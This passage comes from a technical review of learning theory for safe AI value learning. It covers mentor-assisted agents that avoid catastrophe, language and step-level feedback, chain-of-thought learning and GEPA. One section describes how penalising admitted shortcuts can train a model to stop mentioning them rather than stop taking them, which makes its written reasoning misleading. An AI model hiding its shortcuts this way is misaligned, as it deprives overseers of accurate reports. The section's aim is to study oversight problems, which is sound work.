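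Over time, the value of the agent's policy becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter don't say how quickly either happens, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

### Asking when a case looks unfamiliar

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent at each step either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. It asks when a case is too far from those the mentor has already handled, rather than reasoning about whole worlds. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps. The agent never observes payoffs and learns only from the mentor's choices, which makes the model closer to value learning than Kosoy's, where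 the learner knows the rewards.

Having a mentor is not enough to prevent catastrophe. Suppose each case is a number between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 questions still has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will choose the wrong action about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor always acts safely. Plaut and colleagues use this example to prove that, in general, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if it asks about a share of cases that shrinks toward zero.

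Two further assumptions make success possible. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that a learner could learn online if mistakes were harmless. The mentor's choices must also carry over to similar cases. If the learner faces case x but takes the action the mentor chose in case x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe may change by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

The agent runs an ordinary online learning method, which proposes an action and occasionally asks the mentor at random times. Before acting, the agent looks for an earlier case in which the mentor chose the proposed action. If no such case is close enough to the current one, it asks the mentor. The online method keeps the number of wrong actions small, and this check keeps each one from being very dangerous. As T grows, the total extra risk compared with the mentor falls to zero.

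Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents that must also earn reward in environments where actions have lasting effects. Their risk bound holds simultaneously for every possible way of assigning danger to actions, so whichever states turn out to be bad, the agent is hardly more likely than the mentor to reach them. Their measure of regret compares the agent with a mentor who acted independently from the same starting point, so an agent that destroys the server on the first day does not score well just by making the best of what remains. They point out that Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee lacks this property. Cohen and Hutter rely on their separate safety theorem to keep the agent out of traps.

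The growth rates in the table omit constant and logarithmic factors. T is the number of steps, and n is the number of dimensions used to describe a case.

| Result | What the mentor must do | Guarantee | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Avoid every trap and sometimes act optimally | Regret against the best behaviour grows like H^(3/4) | H^(1/4) |
| Cohen and Hutter | Follow some policy on the agent's list and not cause the feared event | Eventually at least the mentor's value, and probably no unprecedented events | Probability falls to zero, with no rate |
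| Plaut and colleagues, risk only | Follow a learnable policy that carries over to similar cases | Extra risk falls like T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
| Plaut and colleagues, risk and reward | The same | Regret against the mentor grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

For a million steps, the last row gives about 32,000 requests with one dimension and about 720,000 with twenty, because the mentor's examples have to cover a twenty-dimensional space. Plaut and colleagues expect starting from existing data to reduce this number considerably.

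In the three-condition rule, any two different actions are at least a distance of 1 apart. Once the threshold for asking falls below 1, the agent has to ask about every new action and gets no benefit from the rule being short. Distance is also a poor guide to danger here, since changing the one feature that records a disclosure can make a safe action disastrous.

### What the mentor and the learner must get right

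These guarantees are only as good as the mentor. A mentor who makes a fatal choice at one step in 100,000 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through a million steps without one, so matching that mentor is worth very little. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to build an application if no mentor for it is nearly always safe. The mentor must also be safe in situations that only the agent would have got into, where human experience may be a poor guide. All of these models assume that the mentor responds before the situation changes.

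Cohen and Hutter point out that people may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves. Asking the mentor "What would you do here?" is therefore safer than asking "Is this plan acceptable?", especially if the plan is long or unusual. However, the learner then finds out about only one choice and may learn nothing about the alternatives.

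The learner also has to know when to ask. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure exactly how far a new case is from earlier ones. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which remains a major open problem. How the learner represents cases is also crucial. In their example, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good representation would have to place them far apart. If the representation leaves out a feature that matters, a dangerous case can look like a familiar one, and the learner will go ahead without asking.

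Taylor also points out that even an AI that judged written descriptions of moral decisions perfectly would first have to describe its own situation in words, and its model of the world might not translate into terms people understand.

Recent work has looked at unfamiliar cases without measuring distance. The learner sees cases from a fixed distribution, but an adversary can insert any number of others. The learner may decline to predict, and *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) counts this as an error only if the case came from the fixed distribution. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, show that a learner that knows this distribution can limit its mistakes to the order of d log T, where d is the VC dimension and T is the number of cases. If the learner doesn't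 know the distribution and the adversary plans the insertions in advance, the learner can keep both mistakes and needless abstentions to the order of √(dT). With a VC dimension of 20 and a million cases, these bounds come to about 280 and 4,500, ignoring constants. Both are small shares of a million, but far too many if each mistake could be irreversible.

### Open problems

*Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists several of these gaps as open problems. It notes that continuing to train a system during use limits only its average regret, so individual errors can still occur. One proposed remedy is to apply similar methods to candidate actions before the system takes any of them.

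Another open problem in the agenda is how a system could decline unsafe or doubtful questions while its overseers still learn as much as possible and total regret stays bounded. This is hard because the cases a system declines are often the ones its overseers most need to see. Blanchard and colleagues partly answer this for simple prediction, because their guarantees also hold for learners that never find out the right label after abstaining.

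Another problem is how to handle traps when the learner's hypothesis class may not contain the true environment. Kosoy, Cohen and Hutter all assume that it does, and Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner knows a class containing the mentor's policy. UK AISI asks for an algorithm that needs no such assumption and whose regret grows more slowly than time, and suggests password-guessing games as the standard test.

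The agenda's question closest to value learning is whether a learner that cannot identify the true reward function from feedback could still find upper and lower limits on it that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions. In the earlier example of a colleague's file, an assistant with a reliable lower limit could leave the file alone while the colleague was away, because deleting it might be terrible. Cohen and Hutter's agent similarly avoids a plan that is worthless in its worst plausible world.

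## Feedback in words and on single steps, 2023 to 2026

A mentor who takes over for one step shows the learner what to do at that step and little else. A mentor who says "Don't send that, it has her address in it" rejects a plan, identifies the faulty part and raises a concern that applies to many other plans. Large language models made it practical to learn from such remarks, and theorists have begun to measure how much they reduce the feedback a learner needs.

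### A learner that never sees its score

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that picks an action in each round and receives text feedback. The action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner never sees it.

The hypotheses are texts too, such as a description of a user's taste in films. Each must be complete enough to determine the reward of every action and the feedback each action would bring. The true hypothesis must be among those the learner considers, and the theory makes three further assumptions:

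1. Given a hypothesis, the learner can work out the reward of any action.
2. The learner has a verifier, which takes an action, the feedback on it and a hypothesis, and returns a loss between 0 and 1. The loss is 0 if the hypothesis is consistent with the feedback.
3. The feedback is unbiased. If a hypothesis is true, no other hypothesis has a lower average loss on the feedback it produces.

Like a software test, the verifier can expose a fault but cannot prove that there are none. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the learner bets on heads. The reply "match" rules out only 0. A plain "miss" rules out nothing, but "miss, and the coin seems to favour tails" is evidence against 0.5.

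The learner only has to judge whether a complaint fits a hypothesis, not predict how a person with given values would word it. This still assumes a lot, because the learner must already understand the language. The third assumption also excludes teachers whom the learner systematically misreads.

### How much a remark reveals

Xu and colleagues measure difficulty by the transfer eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest list of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain after feedback on all the earlier ones. A reward is uncertain if two hypotheses fit that feedback but give the action different rewards. If the dimension is small, a few remarks are enough to determine the reward of every action.

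For the formal version, take two hypotheses η and η′ and suppose η′ is true. Let e_i be the average loss of η on the feedback to action a_i, minus the lowest average loss that any hypothesis achieves there. An action a is ε-transfer dependent on a_1, …, a_n if every pair of hypotheses with

e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n ≤ ε²

also satisfies

|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε,

where r_η(a) is the reward of a under η. Otherwise a is independent of them. The dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every action is ε′-transfer independent of those before it. The older eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, uses differences in reward in both conditions. The new one uses the verifier's loss in the first, so it measures how far the information in words carries over to rewards.

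In the main example, the learner looks for a hidden argument of L steps with S options each, and only one complete sequence earns the reward. The third column gives the orders of magnitude for five steps with ten options each. The fourth column gives the number of wrong attempts a sensible learner may make. The fifth gives the smallest number of replies that could be enough, based on the counting argument for answers with a fixed number of possible values.

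| Feedback on an attempt | Order of the dimension | 5 steps, 10 options | Wrong attempts, worst case | Counting floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | S^L | 100,000 | 99,999 | 17 |
| Place of the first error | S × L | 50 | 45 | 7 |
| Correction of the first error | L | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| The full answer | Constant | Constant | 1 | 1 |

A learner that receives only the reply "wrong" cannot identify which step to change. If the feedback locates the first error, the learner can vary that step until the error moves further along, which takes at most nine failures per step. A correction supplies the right step immediately. Corrections also bring the amount of feedback needed close to the counting floor, while "wrong" alone leaves it far above the floor because nearly every attempt gets the same reply.

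Feedback on every part of an action reduces the number of questions even further. In the running example, finding the only acceptable action can take over a million yes/no questions when the rule specifies all twenty features. If the user comments on each feature of a refused action, one reply reveals the acceptable one. Xu and colleagues give the same example with a string of zeros and ones, where this kind of feedback lowers the dimension to 1.

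They also prove that learning from words is no harder than learning from scores if the verifier can tell apart any two hypotheses that assign different rewards to the same action. Vague replies can fail to meet this condition. For example, "Fine, I suppose" may fit both a user who is content and one who is too polite to object.

### An algorithm that acts on its best guess

HELiX, the algorithm that Xu and colleagues propose, keeps every hypothesis whose average loss is close to the lowest. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it acts on the hypothesis that promises the highest reward, and the reply helps to show whether the promise was real. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret over T rounds is at most on the order of

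T^(3/4) (log N)^(1/4) √d,

where d is the transfer eluder dimension and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. The average loss per round therefore falls like T^(−1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. If the verifier's loss has a suitable squared form, the growth improves to √T and four times as many rounds are enough.

The bound allows for noisy feedback, which makes it weak for small problems. For corrections in the five-step example, its main term guarantees nothing until about 370,000 rounds, although a learner with error-free corrections makes at most five mistakes. An average verifier error of Δ adds regret on the order of √Δ in every round, however long learning continues, so an error of 0.01 could reduce the reward in each round by about a tenth of the maximum.

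The dimension is not a lower bound on the feedback a learner needs. Suppose a user answers every proposal by naming the best action, while the rewards of all the other actions could be anything. The replies never reveal those rewards, so the dimension is infinite, but the learner needs only one reply to act well. HELiX handles this case because it stops exploring once the same action is best under all its hypotheses. Knowing the other rewards still matters when circumstances change, as when the colleague in the earlier file example is away.

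Xu and colleagues tested HELiX with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, on the games Battleship and Minesweeper. In Battleship, the model had 20 turns to sink three hidden ships on each of 20 maps, and was told after each shot whether it had hit something. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover the safe squares. At each turn, the model wrote three hypotheses and an action for each, then scored every action under every hypothesis. If one action scored highest under all three hypotheses, the model played it. Otherwise, it played the action with the highest single score.

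HELiX collected more reward than a version of the model that wrote one hypothesis and acted on it, by a large margin in Minesweeper, but it used about four times as many tokens. It also beat a variant without the check for agreement. Xu and colleagues checked ten Battleship games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the candidates at 96% of steps. These tests compare ways of using the same replies, not words with scores, so they give little evidence of how much human feedback words would save.

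### Scoring every step or only the result

A critic can also judge each step of a piece of work (process supervision) instead of only its result (outcome supervision). In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of a model's mathematical solutions and trained a verifier on those judgments. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates an improvement of about 8% over training on final answers.

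Checking steps takes a lot of human work, and Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that it may bring little statistical advantage. They start from n recorded courses of action, each H steps long and each with only a total score. The learner fits a reward to every possible step so that the sums match the totals, then proceeds as if someone had scored each step. For any policy π, the fitted rewards misjudge its value by at most the order of

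H^(3/2) √(C ln(|R|/δ) / n),

where R is the set of candidate reward functions and 1 − δ is the confidence. C is the largest factor by which π visits some combination of state and action more often than the recorded data does.

A learner can infer the value of single steps from total scores because the same step occurs in many different courses of action. If sending a message without asking lowers the total whatever happens before and after, the learner attributes the loss to that step. It might still overrate an early step and underrate a later one by the same amount. This error does no harm if it cancels in every course, much like potential shaping. If it cancels only in some, the totals of the others reveal it, because the courses that pass through any often-visited state combine many different beginnings with many different endings.

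The result depends on how small C is. Suppose each of twenty steps offers two options, and the choices in the recorded data were made by coin flip. A particular plan then occurs in about one course in a million, but each of its choices occurs in half of them, so C is 2. This assumes that the state at each step doesn't record earlier choices. For a language model that writes word by word, the state is the whole text so far. The last state contains the entire course, and C can rise to about a million. Step scores have the same lack of coverage, so the comparison between the two kinds of feedback still holds, but neither has a useful guarantee.

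A learner that gathers its own data can be worse off. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an efficient method for learning from totals when a limited set of situations covers everything the learner might do. But they also construct a two-step problem where a learner that sees only totals needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number d of reward parameters, even though it knows in advance how its actions change the situation. If it gets a score for each step instead, on the order of d²/ε² attempts are enough.

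Developers can sometimes score steps without asking anyone, by letting a model finish the task many times from a given step and counting how often it succeeds. This works well when a program can check the result, as in mathematics, but a person has to judge each ending when the result depends on someone's values. Jia and colleagues prove that the right score is the advantage, which is how much better an action does than the policy's average from the same state. Scoring each action by the total expected reward after it can favour the wrong policy.

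### Seeing how the teacher reached the answer

The advantage of steps looks much larger in Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*. Here each labelled case comes with the correct reasoning that led to its label, known as a chain of thought. The learner uses both, but only mistakes in the final label count against it. For two hypotheses h1 and h2, define

I(h1, h2) = −ln P(h1 and h2 give the same reasoning and the same label),

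where P is the probability over random cases. Let I(ε) be the smallest such value between the target and any hypothesis with an error above ε. A bad hypothesis survives m cases with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)), so the usual argument for a finite class C gives

m ≥ (ln|C| + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε).

The only change from the bound for random labels is that I(ε) replaces ε, and I(ε) is never smaller than ε. If the reasoning has nothing to do with the label, the two are practically equal and the learner gains nothing from the reasoning. If every piece of reasoning states the whole rule, I(ε) is infinite and one example is enough.

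For the three-condition rule, seeing the user's reasoning helps most with the rare condition. Suppose a user checks whether an action is reversible, then whether they agreed to it, then whether it discloses private data, and stops at the first failure. As in the earlier example, half of all actions pass each of the first two checks, and a hypothesis that omits the privacy check gives the wrong label on one action in 800. But the user checks privacy on every action that passes the first two checks, so the hypothesis's reasoning differs from the user's on one action in four. A learner that sees the reasoning would therefore detect the omission after four random examples on average, compared with 800 from labels alone. This requires the user to mention the checks that an action passes, and people rarely mention that an ordinary action, such as accepting a lunch invitation, discloses no private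 data.

Altabaa and colleagues simulated two classes of rules. For finite automata reading ten symbols, the reasoning was the sequence of states the automaton passed through, which Angluin's L* has to discover by asking questions. The theory predicted a 600-fold saving in examples, and the measured saving over 500 trials was between about 100-fold and 1,000-fold. For a rule that applies the same weighted threshold sixteen times in a row, the theory predicted a sixfold saving, and the measured saving was about fivefold.

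Long reasoning can increase the difference. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) consider a rule that produces a chain of symbols one at a time, reading its own earlier output. If the learner sees the whole chain, the number of examples it needs does not depend on the chain's length. If it sees only the last symbol, the number can grow with the length at almost any rate, from no growth to direct proportion. At the fastest rate, a thousand-step chain could need on the order of a thousand times as many examples as a single step.

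The saving in examples also has a limit. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that a learner can manage with final answers alone if it has about 40M/ε times as many examples as a learner that sees the steps, where M is the number of steps. This comparison requires the learner that sees the steps to reach an error 24 times smaller. The proof fills in the missing reasoning in every possible way, trains a learner on each version and tests the results against fresh answers. With 100 examples of sixteen yes/no steps each, that means about 2^1600 versions, far more than any real learner could process. Visible reasoning therefore saves computation as well as examples.

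### Why the two results do not conflict

Jia and colleagues study a learner that always sees the steps and lacks only their separate scores, as when a user watches an assistant's plan unfold and then says "that was bad." In the setting of Altabaa and colleagues, the learner sees steps only if it is given the reasoning, which a user can provide by explaining how they reached their own verdict.

They also differ in what they count as a large saving. Jia and colleagues ignore factors that are polynomial in the number of steps, H, and their bound on the number of scored courses contains H³. For ten steps, H³ is 1,000, so even a 600-fold difference would fall within the factors they ignore. Their theorem rules out an exponential advantage for step scores when the data has good coverage, but it doesn't show that step scores are a waste of money for a developer with a fixed budget.

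Learning from a teacher's reasoning as well as its labels can even give worse results than learning from the labels alone. Altabaa and colleagues describe a class that contains a hypothesis with perfect labels but none whose reasoning ever matches the teacher's. A learner that tries to match both the labels and the reasoning rates every hypothesis as equally bad and may choose any of them, though it would have done well by ignoring the reasoning. The same could happen with a user who judges actions consistently but makes up the reasons afterwards.

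### When the learner writes the reasoning

All of this assumes that the model's written reasoning is an accurate record, and training can make it less accurate. If a developer penalises every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty equally well by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

Such a penalty, which is a form of step feedback, can make later feedback less informative. A developer reading the reasoning afterwards would find fewer admitted shortcuts and could easily conclude that the model had learned the intended lesson. The theory of visible reasoning doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the teacher supplies the reasoning and the learner has nothing to gain by changing it. When the learner writes the reasoning, training favours whatever wording avoids the penalty. Showing a model good reasoning is therefore a safer use of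 step feedback than scoring the reasoning it writes.

### Written critiques in place of scores

In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of improving a language model on a task. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, adjusts the model's weights using a numerical score for each attempt. Their own method, GEPA, rewrites the model's instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. GEPA runs the model on a few cases, collects the model's reasoning and written feedback such as error messages or failed criteria, and asks a language model to diagnose the problem and revise the instructions. GEPA keeps a revision if the score on those cases improves.

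The table gives results for Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on six tasks. The privacy task requires the model to delegate work without giving away private information.

| Method | Average score, six tasks | Privacy task | Competition mathematics | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.2 | 80.8 | 27.3 | 0 |
| GRPO (scores) | 48.9 | 86.7 | 38.0 | 24,000 |
| GEPA (written feedback) | 54.9 | 91.9 | 32.0 | 3,936 on average |

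GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks and worse on competition mathematics. GEPA used most of its attempts to choose between candidate instructions. On four tasks, it matched GRPO's best validation score after learning from 102, 32, 6 and 179 attempts.

These figures overstate what the words contributed, because GEPA also differs from the other method in changing instructions rather than weights. Its search matters too, since it builds on any set of instructions that does best on at least one training case. When Agrawal and colleagues kept the written feedback but always built on the set with the best overall score, the average gain on four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1, so about half of the improvement depended on the search.

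Instructions have a weakness too, since irrelevant text can disrupt them. When the researchers looked for harmful additions instead of helpful ones, they found that irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a mathematics test from 76% to 10%, even though the instructions still included the original task and the required answer format. A value that an assistant holds only as a sentence in its instructions could be just as easy to disrupt.

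Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use critiques to change the model's weights. They note that ordinary reinforcement learning gets as little as one bit of information from each attempt, while a critique can locate the error or suggest a fix. In their setup, a judge critiques the model's first answer and the model revises it. The goal of training is to improve the first answer, since users won't be there to criticise every draft. Rewarding good results over both turns mostly taught the model to revise well after criticism, rather than to write better first answers.

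Their first remedy trains the model to give the revised answer on the first attempt. The usual method compares each revision with the average revision for the same problem. If critiques make 95% of revisions succeed, a group of eight will all succeed about two-thirds of the time. Every revision then scores the same as the average, so the model learns nothing from that group. Comparing revisions with the average first answer instead lets the model keep learning until its first answers are good too. A second remedy trains the model to predict the critique, which also lets it criticise its own drafts later. Both remedies beat strong baselines on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

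Programs or other models wrote the critiques in both projects, so the savings were not in people's time. The results show that a model can learn more from each attempt when the feedback is in words, but a person may need several minutes to write a useful critique and only seconds to pick the better of two answers. A fair test for value learning would fix the number of minutes people spend giving feedback, not the number of attempts.

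### Teaching the reasons behind a rule

A user can also explain why a rule exists. In learning theory terms, a reason can change the hypothesis class, which a label cannot do. Suppose the user in the running example says that an action must not disclose private data "because the people concerned never agreed to it". An assistant that understands this can conclude that it should not secretly record a call, although none of the twenty features covers recordings. It might also conclude that disclosing data is fine when those people have agreed. The three-condition rule forbids disclosure even then, so either the rule was too simple or the assistant has taken the reason too far, and the user may not know which until the case comes up.

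A reason therefore covers more cases than a rule but gives less definite guidance in each. To test whether this tradeoff is worthwhile, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same rules, give only one of them the reasons, and compare their behaviour in situations the rules don't cover. Reasons are likely to help mainly there. For a short list of absolute prohibitions, a plain rule leaves less room for a convenient interpretation.

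### What pretraining had already supplied

The correction "It gives away private data" helps only a learner that can already recognise private data. Xu and colleagues assume this knowledge by giving their learner a working verifier. Agrawal and colleagues credit much of GEPA's efficiency to what language models already know about language. These methods seem to need less feedback partly because the model has already learned from feedback that other people gave in its training texts.

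Pretraining can also make some values more probable than others before the user says anything. Let p be the probability that the model gives the user's true rule at the start, and suppose it always chooses the most probable rule that fits the labels. The calculation for random cases then gives

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)).

If all 3.5 billion rules in the running example are equally likely, the bound is the earlier figure of about 2,500 cases for 1% error with 95% confidence. If pretraining has raised the true rule's probability to one in a thousand, about 990 cases are enough, and the missing information falls from 31.7 bits to about 10. But if the user's values are unusual and the model assigns them a probability of one in a trillion, the bound rises to about 3,060 cases. Pretraining reduces the required cases most for users whose values resemble those in the training text, and can make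 unusual users' values harder to learn.

On GEPA's privacy task, Qwen3 8B scored 80.8 before receiving any feedback, and written feedback added 11 points, so most of the competence was there from the start. Instructions that GEPA produced using Qwen3 8B also raised the average score of a different model, GPT-4.1 Mini, by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for instructions produced using GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Both models evidently interpreted the same sentences in much the same way.

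Feedback can give a model knowledge it lacks, provided the model can read it. Agrawal and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write programs for a newly introduced type of AMD chip. Even after ten rounds of corrections on each program, its code used only 4.3% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. Their method, GEPA, gave feedback that included passages from technical manuals chosen to match each failure, and the average rose to 30.5%. The model already understood language well enough to learn unfamiliar facts from a few pages of text.

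An unusual value may be just as easy to convey. Someone who objects to being photographed can say so in one sentence, and a model that understands the sentence needs no examples of photographs. Conveying a value is harder when the user and the model use the same word differently. A model trained on millions of discussions of "privacy" will have a settled meaning for the word. A user who means something broader may never notice the difference, because the model will seem to understand every explanation they give.
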